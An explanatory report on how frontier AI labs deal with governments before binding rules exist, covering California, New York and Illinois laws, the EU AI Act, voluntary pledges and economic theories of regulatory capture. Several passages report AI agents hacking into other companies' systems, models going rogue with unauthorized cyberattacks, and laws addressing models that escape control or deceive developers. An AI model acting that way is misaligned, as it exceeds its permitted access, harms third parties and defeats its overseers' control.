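# How frontier AI labs engage governments before binding AI regulation exists

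## Who the labs are and which rules already bind them

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains some of the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models write, program and reason across many subjects, and can now carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Training one costs so much that few companies try. Five companies lead the field in the United States: OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (the owner of Facebook) and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, which makes Grok).

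Since 2023 these companies have signed promises with governments, handed over unreleased models for official testing, sold to armed forces and asked for laws. They did much of this as early engagement, meaning dealings with a government that binding regulation does not yet require. To judge why a company did any of it, readers first need to know what the law already required. Publishing a safety policy a month before a statute takes effect is different from publishing one when no statute is expected.

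### Whom the labs deal with, and how

In Washington the labs' main technical contact is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also renamed that year. Both need a company's consent to examine its models for dangerous abilities. The Defense Department buys the labs' products, and the White House negotiates pledges and issues orders to federal agencies. Regulators in the strict sense are newer to the subject: the European Commission's AI Office, California's Office of Emergency Services and its attorney general, and New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT).

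Early engagement takes five main forms:

- A pledge, or voluntary commitment, is a public promise to a government with no penalty written into it. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that relies largely on voluntary measures such as safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).
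- A testing agreement lets a government body examine a model, usually before the public can use it. CAISI has such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI.
- A contract makes the state a customer. In 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.
- Investment or equity gives the state a financial stake. OpenAI has offered shares to the US government.
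- Lobbying is the attempt to shape the law itself. An analysis by the California Assembly lists Anthropic among the supporters of the state's frontier AI bill, SB 53, and several technology trade groups among its opponents.

Pledges, contracts and shareholdings bind a company to very different degrees. A company can drop a pledge and suffer only some embarrassment, but a court will enforce a contract, and a shareholder remains until it chooses to sell.

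### Four terms

Regulation means a legal duty that a public authority can enforce with penalties or orders. Under self-regulation, the industry writes the rules and checks its own conduct; a lab's internal safety policy is the simplest example. The two can overlap, because a statute can require a company to follow rules that the company wrote, as statutes in California and New York do.

Federal preemption occurs when a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Congress can choose how far it goes. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that "floor preemption" displaces state laws weaker than the federal one but keeps those that are more protective. A federal ceiling would displace the stricter laws too. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a panel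 where Matt Schruers, the head of an industry association, argued that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, answered that states can try out different approaches and give Congress examples to build on.

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation bends towards the interests of the industry it should govern. A company's support for a bill does not prove capture, since a good rule may also suit the company. What legislators removed from the bill, and at whose request, is better evidence.

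### The United States: no federal statute, three state laws

The US has no binding federal regulation of frontier AI, though some binding rules exist elsewhere. Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI, and much of the executive branch's effort over the past year went into restraining the states. An executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a theory that federal rules already override some state laws. Broadband Breakfast notes that none of these is a statute. Another executive order, in June 2026, created only a voluntary process for showing models to the government before release.

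The federal government can already use general law to restrict a frontier model suddenly. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that on June 12, 2026 the government issued an export control directive barring non-US citizens from using two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. But federal law places no standing duty on developers to assess the dangers of their models and report them.

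Three states have set rules for frontier AI developers, starting with California. Its governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), and the law took effect in January 2026. The text, reproduced in an archive of AI laws as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

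Most of the duties fall on the large developers. Each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally. Penalties run up to $1 million, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50.

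The definitions are narrow. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, and if the model did one of three things: gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", but loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model broke into another company's servers and nobody was hurt, the developer would have to report it only if the damage reached the catastrophic scale, or if the model had deceived its developer outside a test in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. This is a considerable gap, given that AP has reported models that have "gone rogue with unauthorized cyberattacks"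 this year.

The developer also writes the framework that the other requirements depend on. California's legislators acknowledged in the bill that the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, and said a mandate was needed because their disclosures were uneven. A company now breaks the law if it violates its own framework, but it may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It does not need any official's approval to release a model.

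New York followed California closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, with the same two thresholds and almost the same framework duty. The text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, goes further in some respects:

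- A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of establishing it, or of learning facts that make it reasonable to believe one occurred.
- Large developers must register, disclose their main owners if they are privately held, and pay the running costs of the office that supervises them.
- That office may write further reporting rules by itself.

New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual sales, and for the leading labs the share is far smaller. The power to add reporting rules without going back to the legislature may matter more than the fines. New York is preparing to use the law. Its registration portal opened on November 10 (Infobae, *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas*, 2026), and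 a week later the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

The third law, Illinois SB 315, also takes effect at the beginning of 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it resembles the other two but adds independent audits of a developer's compliance. The audits begin in 2028. CSIS found that drafts of both the California and the New York law at some point required third-party evaluation, but legislators in both states removed it, in New York's case after fierce opposition. In 2024 California's governor vetoed an earlier and much more demanding bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, whereas the bills that passed mirrored what the companies were already doing.

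That record could reflect regulatory capture, or legislators starting with what they knew to be workable. CSIS leans toward the second reading and describes a "coevolution" of governments and companies. The removal of the audits is evidence that industry influenced the content of the laws, but it does not settle whether the stricter bills would have served the public better. Illinois shows that industry's influence has limits.

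### Europe and China

The European Union has the strongest powers over the labs outside China. Since August 2025, its AI Act, adopted in 2024, has placed duties on the makers of general-purpose models (the Act's term for models that can perform many different tasks). The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a company to restrict or withdraw the model, and fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

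The EU's heaviest duties start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the AI Office can designate smaller models as well. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above the American threshold in May 2026, all from xAI and OpenAI, and about fifteen more between the two thresholds. That count is probably too low, because companies seldom disclose how much computing power they use. Reports on New York's portal name Anthropic among the companies that must register, although CSIS counted none of its models above the American threshold.

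For models above the European line, developers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act words these duties broadly and leaves the detail to a Code of Practice that companies may choose to sign. So even in the strictest Western system a voluntary document does much of the work. The four sets of rules differ most visibly in how fast a company must report an incident and in whether anyone outside the company checks its work:

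| Rules | Deadline for reporting an incident | Check by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The Code requires outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| California SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Optional; the company discloses whether it used one |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Optional; the company discloses whether it used one |
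| Illinois SB 315 | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Compulsory audits from 2028 |

China differs because it adopted binding rules early. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023 and cover services open to the public in China. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. A Chinese developer that brings a chatbot to the regulator before launch is therefore mostly complying with existing law, so its behavior is weak evidence of why companies approach governments voluntarily.

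In the West, some of what AI labs promised voluntarily has become law within about two years. When leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, their promises were new, because the EU's AI Act had not yet come into force and no US state had a comparable law. California now requires large American labs to publish a safety framework, so promising to publish one no longer counts as early engagement. Only commitments that go beyond state or European law still do, such as letting CAISI test a model before release.

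### Congress after the November 2026 elections

The United States still has no federal statute on frontier AI, but the next Congress may consider one. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). When they take control in January 2027, they will decide which bills get hearings and votes, and they will be able to subpoena the companies. The outgoing majority concentrated on supporting innovation. In one exit poll cited by the law firm Crowell & Moring, 56 percent of respondents called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

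To pass most bills, Democrats must find at least four Republican votes in the Senate, because overcoming a filibuster takes 60. Trump can then veto the bill. "I have total veto power, so they have to come to us," he told the New York Times, according to Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026). Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, which with full attendance means 67 senators and 290 representatives. A united Democratic party would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House. Some Republicans want limits on AI, but nothing so far suggests that many would defy the president to pass them.

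A federal law will therefore probably need the president's signature, and his most likely condition is that it preempt state laws. The White House wants a national standard that does so, while the Democratic co-author of the leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws survive. Lawmakers had not resolved this disagreement by early December, AP reported. The election also left Democrats with 30 governorships, six more than before, and full control of six more state governments, so states may well move faster than Congress. Each new state law would give the labs another reason to want a federal one, and would give Democrats more to lose by agreeing to override stricter state laws.

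## Why a company would seek out the state before it has to

Frontier AI labs have often gone to governments before any law required it. Companies usually keep regulators at a distance, because compliance costs money and an official who learns about a product may decide to restrict it. The labs have seven plausible reasons to act differently. A lab may believe that its technology poses dangers no single company can manage. It may want to prevent stricter rules, or to burden its competitors with rules that it can meet cheaply. It may want the government to buy its products, or to provide money and bear risk. It may need protection from hostile officials or an angry public. Or it may want its country to stay ahead of China.

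A company can issue much the same press release whichever of the seven reasons it has for approaching the state, but its behaviour should differ. Economists have worked out some of the differences in detail.

### Danger that no firm can manage alone

Testing a model takes staff and time, and a lab that delays a release for testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. Every lab might prefer that all of them test for longer, but none wants to do so alone. A binding rule solves this problem by holding every lab to the same standard. So a company can ask for regulation both because it fears the technology and because it doesn't want caution to put it at a disadvantage to its competitors.

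Fear of the danger is the most flattering of the seven motives, so a company has reason to claim it whether or not it is true. One can test the claim by looking at how the company treats rules that would hurt it. A company that fears the danger should support penalties that could fall on itself, and should keep supporting a rule after learning that it would delay the company's own model. It would also want the rule to cover its strongest competitors, but so would a company that simply wanted to hurt them.

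### Regulation that an industry wants

In 1971 the economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that an industry usually acquires the regulation it lives under, and that the rules work mainly for its benefit. He accepted that some rules hurt, such as special taxes on whiskey, but treated them as exceptions. The state can compel people, which no company may do, and an industry can profit from that power in four ways:

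- a direct subsidy;
- limits on the entry of new competitors;
- action against substitutes or in favour of complements (butter producers want less margarine and more bread);
- fixed prices with the law behind them.

Stigler argued that an industry with that much influence would rather have limits on entry than cash, because cash would attract new firms to claim a share, while limits on entry keep the gains with existing firms. By his account, American quotas on imported oil cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, though $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. Refiners preferred the quotas because they would have had to share the cash with new refiners.

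Voters put up with this because each loses little from any one rule and seldom finds it worth learning about. The industry gains a great deal, and can offer politicians votes and money. Stigler conjectured that a concentrated industry can put more resources into such a campaign, which would fit a field with five leading American companies. But he also listed limits on what an industry gets. Procedure causes delay, outsiders get a say, and small firms do better in politics than in the market. For example, the smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8 percent. The AI laws in California and New York similarly spare smaller developers most duties.

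Stigler's best evidence concerned limits on the weight of trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to the roads. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where railway journeys were long enough that trucks posed little threat. His second test, on the licensing of occupations such as barbers and dentists, gave much weaker results, which he called "not robust".

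In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies the argument to AI. He expects companies the size of Google and Facebook to shape the rules that lawmakers write to constrain them. He concludes that legislatures should mostly leave new technology to general law, such as contract law and liability for harm.

Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler's 1971 article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture." Later writers nevertheless learned from it to find capture wherever regulation disappointed them. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that many such findings rest on little evidence. They are especially critical of inferring purpose from effect, as when a researcher shows that a rule hurt small firms more than large ones and concludes that the large firms wanted it for that reason.

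One of Carpenter and Moss's examples is a federal limit on cotton dust in workplaces. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed in 1992 that large firms had stopped asking for changes to the limit once they complied with it, and he presumed that they now valued it as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule may have lasted because of inertia, because the public supported it, or because American institutions make any policy hard to change.

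Moss and Carpenter's own definition of capture, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, also requires that the industry has bent regulation through its "intent and action." Under weak capture, a rule serves the public less well than it could but still does more good than harm. Under strong capture, the public would be better off without the rule. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is far less common.

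An essay that ProMarket published for the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article defends his contribution but concedes that he overclaimed. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman has offered a more modest version of the theory, in which a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still protect large firms. For example, established drug companies can afford to prove a new drug safe and effective far more easily than small ones can, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the market.

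Peltzman's argument makes no claim about what the large firms intended, so it meets Carpenter and Moss's objection, although he did not write it as a reply to them. For the same reason, it does little to explain the firms' motives. If a federal AI law turns out to favour the leading labs, that will show who gained from it, but not why the labs supported it.

The idea of capture is also hard to apply to AI in Washington. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket judging policy against the aims of the statute behind it, but frontier AI has no federal statute.

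### Raising rivals' costs

A company may support a rule because it burdens rivals more than itself, a strategy known as raising rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared this with selling at a loss to drive a competitor out. Selling at a loss gives up money now in the hope of profit later, and the larger firm loses more. Raising rivals' costs makes them cut output, so the larger firm can immediately raise its price or take their customers, even if no rival leaves the market. They wrote that a compulsory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. Salop and Scheffman (1986), in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, listed lobbying for regulation unfavourable to rivals among the ways to raise their costs.

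Their condition for profit is simple. A firm earns its price minus its average cost on each unit it sells. If it keeps its output the same, it gains from a rule whenever

rise in market price > rise in its own average cost.

Suppose a rule adds $1 to the dominant firm's cost per unit and makes its rivals cut production, which raises the market price by $3. The dominant firm then earns $2 more on every unit. The price rises most when the rule sharply increases rivals' cost of producing one more unit, and when customers won't easily give up the product.

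Much of the cost of AI safety rules doesn't work that way, because a developer must write a safety framework and hire evaluators however many customers it has. As an illustration with invented figures, take a rule that costs every developer $5 million a year:

| Developer | Annual revenue | Cost of compliance | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $20 billion | $5 million | 0.025 percent |
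| Small | $50 million | $5 million | 10 percent |

The small developer spends a share of its revenue 400 times as large as the large developer does, but that alone doesn't help the large one. A fixed cost doesn't change the expense of serving one more customer, so a small developer that stays in business has no reason to sell less or charge more. The large developer profits only if the small one closes or if others decide not to enter the market. Otherwise, it has spent $5 million and faces the same competition as before.

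Lawmakers can also prevent the effect by exempting smaller companies, as California and New York largely have. A lab that backed those laws to hurt a competitor must therefore have been targeting a large one, most likely one that had spent less on safety, since a lab that already publishes a safety framework pays little extra when the law requires one.

Companies with such motives often have respectable allies. Bruce Yandle described this pattern in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. He had joined a federal council in 1976 to review proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics. To his surprise, people from the affected industries did not always oppose costly rules, and sometimes feared that he and his colleagues would get rid of those rules.

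Yandle's name for the pattern, "bootleggers and Baptists", comes from laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for such laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, like them because they shut the legal competition for a day. The two groups don't have to cooperate. Yandle thought a business gains most from regulation that addresses a real public concern, because citizens then see only the public purpose. He later called the theory "crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, and it is easy to apply to almost anything, but it is useful here as a warning about coalitions. People who fear a catastrophe and a company that wants fewer competitors could support the same licensing law, and the sincerity of the first group would not be evidence of the company's motives. A single AI company may well have both motives.

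### Heading off the law

A company can also take a voluntary step to make a stricter law less likely. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000; working paper 1998) models when this is profitable, using pollution as the example. Firms first decide how much pollution to prevent voluntarily. Consumers see the result and decide whether to spend time and money organising and lobbying for a law. Finally, the firms produce and sell under whatever rules result.

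Firms benefit because the public must inform itself, organise and lobby to get a law, while a voluntary improvement requires none of this. The public will therefore settle for somewhat less than a law would have given it.

A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows how much less. Let *m* be the safety standard that a law would impose and *v* the standard that a company adopts voluntarily. The public values each step of safety at *b*, and a campaign costs it *K*. It campaigns only if

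*b*(*m* − *v*) > *K*,

that is, only if the gain from replacing the voluntary standard with the legal one exceeds the cost of the campaign. The cheapest voluntary standard that prevents the law is therefore

*v* = *m* − *K*/*b*.

With *m* = 10, *b* = 2 and *K* = 6, the company must offer 7. If complying with a standard costs the square of that standard, the company pays 49 instead of the 100 it would pay under the law. If campaigning becomes easier, perhaps because an advocacy group already has members and staff, and *K* falls to 2, the company must offer 9 and pay 81. If *K* is 20 or more, the public never campaigns and the company doesn't have to offer anything.

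So voluntary effort should grow as the public finds it easier to organise. But Maxwell and colleagues found that it may collapse if organising becomes very easy, because forestalling the law then costs more than fighting it. The example reproduces this if a campaign has only an even chance of success, which halves what the public expects to gain from it. With *K* = 6, the company can prevent the campaign with a standard of 4, at a cost of 16. With *K* = 2, it needs a standard of 8, at a cost of 64. Doing nothing gives it an even chance of paying 100, or 50 on average, so it does better to prevent the campaign when *K* = 6 and to do nothing when *K* = 2.

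When an industry has several companies, each would prefer that the others take the voluntary steps that could forestall a law. Such steps can still work, but under a narrower range of conditions than if the companies acted together. Competing labs therefore have a reason to sign the same pledge on the same day.

Maxwell and colleagues assume in their model that firms cannot reverse a voluntary step. A factory that has installed cleaner equipment, for example, is unlikely to rip it out, so the public keeps what it was offered. Under that assumption, and some others about how lobbying works, they found that firms and the public are both better off than if they had fought over a law. An AI lab can withdraw a safety pledge much more easily. If it does so after the bill has died, the public loses both the law and the pledge, and must organise again.

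The evidence for the model comes from 17 toxic chemicals. Regulations did not limit their release at the time, yet US emissions fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992. Maxwell and colleagues used membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that states with more members per capita had lower emissions per dollar of industrial output. Their analysis allowed for the possibility that pollution itself affects membership.

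That evidence supports the theory but doesn't rule out other explanations. From 1987 a federal law made companies disclose their emissions, and the firms whose share prices fell most when the figures were first published later cut emissions more than others in their industry. They may have feared regulation or simply been responding to their shareholders.

Two later models add to the list of things to look for. Baron (2014), in *Self-Regulation in Private and Public Politics*, treats self-regulation and lobbying as substitutes. When activists make an issue matter more to voters, lobbying becomes more expensive, and the firm regulates itself more and lobbies less. It goes just far enough that the legislature can no longer agree on anything stricter. In Washington, where any strict bill would struggle to pass, that point may not be far off. State legislatures are the more credible threat at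 present, and a lab trying to forestall law should respond mainly to them. (In finance, industry bodies write rules under a public supervisor, which changes the bargain because members cannot easily back out.)

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2013) finds that firms regulate themselves to pre-empt government regulation when a regulator exists. Without a regulator, activists keep up costly boycotts to win concessions from the firm directly, and the firm would be better off if it had no way to regulate itself. A company may therefore make promises because its customers are angry, even if no official threatens it.

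### Sales, money, protection and China

A company can seek out the government to make sales without having any view about regulation. It will go to the agencies with budgets and bargain over price, quantity and terms of use. It may still talk a lot about safety, since a buyer of military software cares about reliability, and it may offer free testing to show its product. Its motive becomes visible when the customer wants something that the company's safety policy forbids, because a company that mainly wants the sale will change the policy.

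Public support can be a grant, a loan, a guarantee or an indemnity, which is a promise by the state to pay damages for which the company would otherwise be liable. Stigler's point about cash implies that a company should prefer help that newcomers cannot share, such as help tied to sites and power supplies it already controls. The sign of this motive is a specific request on which an investment depends. If the government refuses and the company builds on the same scale anyway, it may have wanted the help but didn't need it.

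Some officials can do a company great harm without a new law. They can cancel its contracts, open an investigation or restrict its models, as they did with Anthropic's in June 2026. A company seeking protection is likely to court whoever holds that power soon after a threat, and to lose interest when that person leaves office. A company facing public anger needs a more visible response, such as a promise to share wealth or protect jobs, even if the promise does little to change its business.

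National rivalry is harder to test as a motive. An executive may sincerely think that the United States must develop powerful AI before China does, but the same claim also helps a company that wants a contract, a subsidy or lighter regulation. An executive who believes this should accept limits on sales to China that cost the company money, and should want the government to help American competitors too. A company with no Chinese customers gives up nothing by supporting such limits, so its support is weak evidence of sincerity.

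### What each motive predicts

The table gives the behaviour that best separates each motive from the rest, and what would count against it.

| Motive | What to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Danger no firm can manage alone | The company supports rules with penalties that could cost it as much as its rivals, even when they delay its own model | It praises regulation in general and opposes enforcement |
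| Heading off stricter rules | Voluntary effort grows when a strict bill may pass and shrinks when the bill dies | It works to get the strict bill passed |
| Raising rivals' costs | It wants a compulsory rule that it already meets, and opposes exemptions for competitors | It supports exemptions for the competitors the rule would hurt most |
| Sales | It goes to agencies with budgets and changes its policies to suit the buyer | It gives up a contract to keep its own limits on use |
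| Public money or risk-bearing | It asks for a particular sum, guarantee or indemnity and makes investment depend on it | It invests just as much after a refusal |
| Protection from officials or public anger | It acts soon after a threat and aims at whoever can end it | It behaves the same way when no threat exists |
| National rivalry with China | It gives up Chinese business and supports help for American competitors | It mentions China only when a rule would cost it money |

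None of these is conclusive by itself. A company may oppose an exemption to burden a small competitor or because it thinks the competitor's model is dangerous. It would help to know whether the company also supports public money to help small developers comply, which would reduce the danger without driving them out of the market.

### Why motive is hard to prove

A lab usually has several motives for the same act. By letting the government test a model, it may learn about a real danger, weaken the case for compulsory testing and please a possible customer. Even its chief executive may not know which motive mattered most, and the staff who fear the technology are often not the staff who negotiate contracts. It is easier to tell which motive matters most when they conflict, such as when a bill would reduce a danger but delay the company's next launch, or when a contract requires it to drop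 a safety limit.

Companies and governments hold these talks in private, so outsiders see the final pledge or contract but usually not what each side asked for and gave up. Both sides have reasons to describe the result as a gain for safety, because the company wants to look responsible and the official wants to look effective. Interviews with people close to the talks can provide some of the missing detail, though those people also have reputations to protect.

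In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that regulated railways. He wrote that the Interstate Commerce Commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Scholars have cited the letter ever since as proof that the railways captured their regulator, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it records only what one interested observer expected. Evidence that the commission favoured the railways would have to come from its decisions.

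Almost no public document from the labs is as candid as Olney's letter. A company gives up nothing by speaking in favour of regulation, so a speech is weak evidence of any of the seven motives. The amendments a company seeks are better evidence of its motives, and also of capture.

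## Voluntary pledges signed with governments, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023 the leading AI companies have signed three sets of safety promises with governments: one with the White House in July 2023, one at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, and one with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed all three. A signed pledge is better evidence than a speech because it has a dated text that outsiders can compare with what the company did afterwards.

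### The three texts

The Biden White House obtained the first set. Seven companies signed in July 2023 (the four above plus Amazon, Microsoft and the start-up Inflection), eight more followed in September, among them Nvidia and IBM, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, describe a three-page document with eight promises. The companies would:

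- test their models for dangers, using both their own staff and outside experts (a practice known as red-teaming);
- share information about dangers with each other and with governments;
- protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since anyone who steals them can run it;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- develop ways to mark or identify AI-generated sound and images;
- publish what their models can do and where they fail;
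- research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
- support work on problems such as cancer and climate change, and help train students and workers.

The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4, so it would not have covered new models from a company that trailed the leaders. The September version fixed this by covering any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one.

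Sixteen companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included xAI, which had not signed in 2023, and firms from France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China (Zhipu). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to state what level of risk the company would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't do so. This is the most demanding clause in the three texts. But each company sets its own limits without needing anyone's approval, so it can set them high enough that it never has to stop.

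The 2026 accord fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed both earlier texts, did not sign the accord.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 15 companies, then Apple in 2024 | 16 companies from six countries | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
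| Main promises | Test models, share information, protect weights, report publicly | Publish a safety framework; stop if risks exceed its limits | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, a board committee |
| Deadline | None | Framework by February 2025 | None in the text; companies agreed dates in December 2026 |
| Who checks | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular; companies explain what role outsiders have, if any | An auditor that each company hires |
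| Penalty for a breach | None | None | None |

The 2023 text covered topics from child safety to job training, while the 2026 accord deals almost entirely with how a company supervises its own models. The accord is the only one of the three pledges that requires an outside check on whether a company's controls work. But its provisions on controls and audits do not commit signatories to publish the auditor's findings or to stop work on a model that proves too dangerous.

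The 2023 promises may still stand. Wang and colleagues note that they remained in place after the repeal of Biden's short-lived executive order on AI. It is unclear whether the laws in California and New York have now ended them, because the 2023 text does not specify which regulations would do so.

### What the 2026 signatories promised

In 2026, companies raised the alarm first, when OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower development of new models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Trump dismissed such warnings, but on September 29 he met the companies' leaders at the White House and signed the accord with them.

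The accord let the administration answer public concern without a new law. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The companies got the president's signature on a document that leaves the standards to them. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball concludes that the United States will stay with self-regulation, although some of the signatories were asking for binding rules in the same month.

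Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the four "layers of controls and audits" at length. The innermost layer, internal controls, requires a company to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company must also ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways." This clause is unusual because it commits the company to a result, so a developer whose model breaks into another company's servers has plainly broken its pledge. But the controls do not require the company to tell anyone about such a break-in, and California's law requires a report only in narrow circumstances, so the public may learn of one only if the developer or the victim chooses to disclose it.

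A separate internal team must check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. This probably adds little work for the signatories, because many AI developers already have internal safety teams, according to Crowell & Moring.

The outside auditor is a bigger step, because California and New York leave outside evaluation optional. Under the accord, each company must have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether its controls are "operating as intended". However, the company decides what it intends, so a lab with lax controls could pass if they work as designed.

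The signatories also did not agree on who may act as an auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. She has a commercial interest in the answer because she runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, but the problem is real, since an auditor that depends on six possible clients has reason to keep them happy. California may solve part of this problem. According to Crowell & Moring, it adopted laws in October 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors.

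Finally, an independent committee of each company's board must receive reports from the internal team and the auditor, and make sure the company fixes the problems they find. How much this adds will depend on the company. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes, so the committee would have little power to overrule him.

The accord also says, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." The signatories did not promise to support a bill, and the sentence gives no date or condition for when to legislate. A company could cite it to argue for a federal law next year or for waiting another five years.

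Until then, the signatories will meet regularly to agree on standards. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development, and the labs have sought an antitrust exemption.

### From signatures to deadlines

On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. He had ordered agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" on the day he signed the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office.

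The force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, as Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. That puts its deadline around February 12, 2027. The force asked the president's council of science advisers to study risks to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, risks from biology and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and risks from weak control over models. With Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, Clayton also leads a working group on the accord, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

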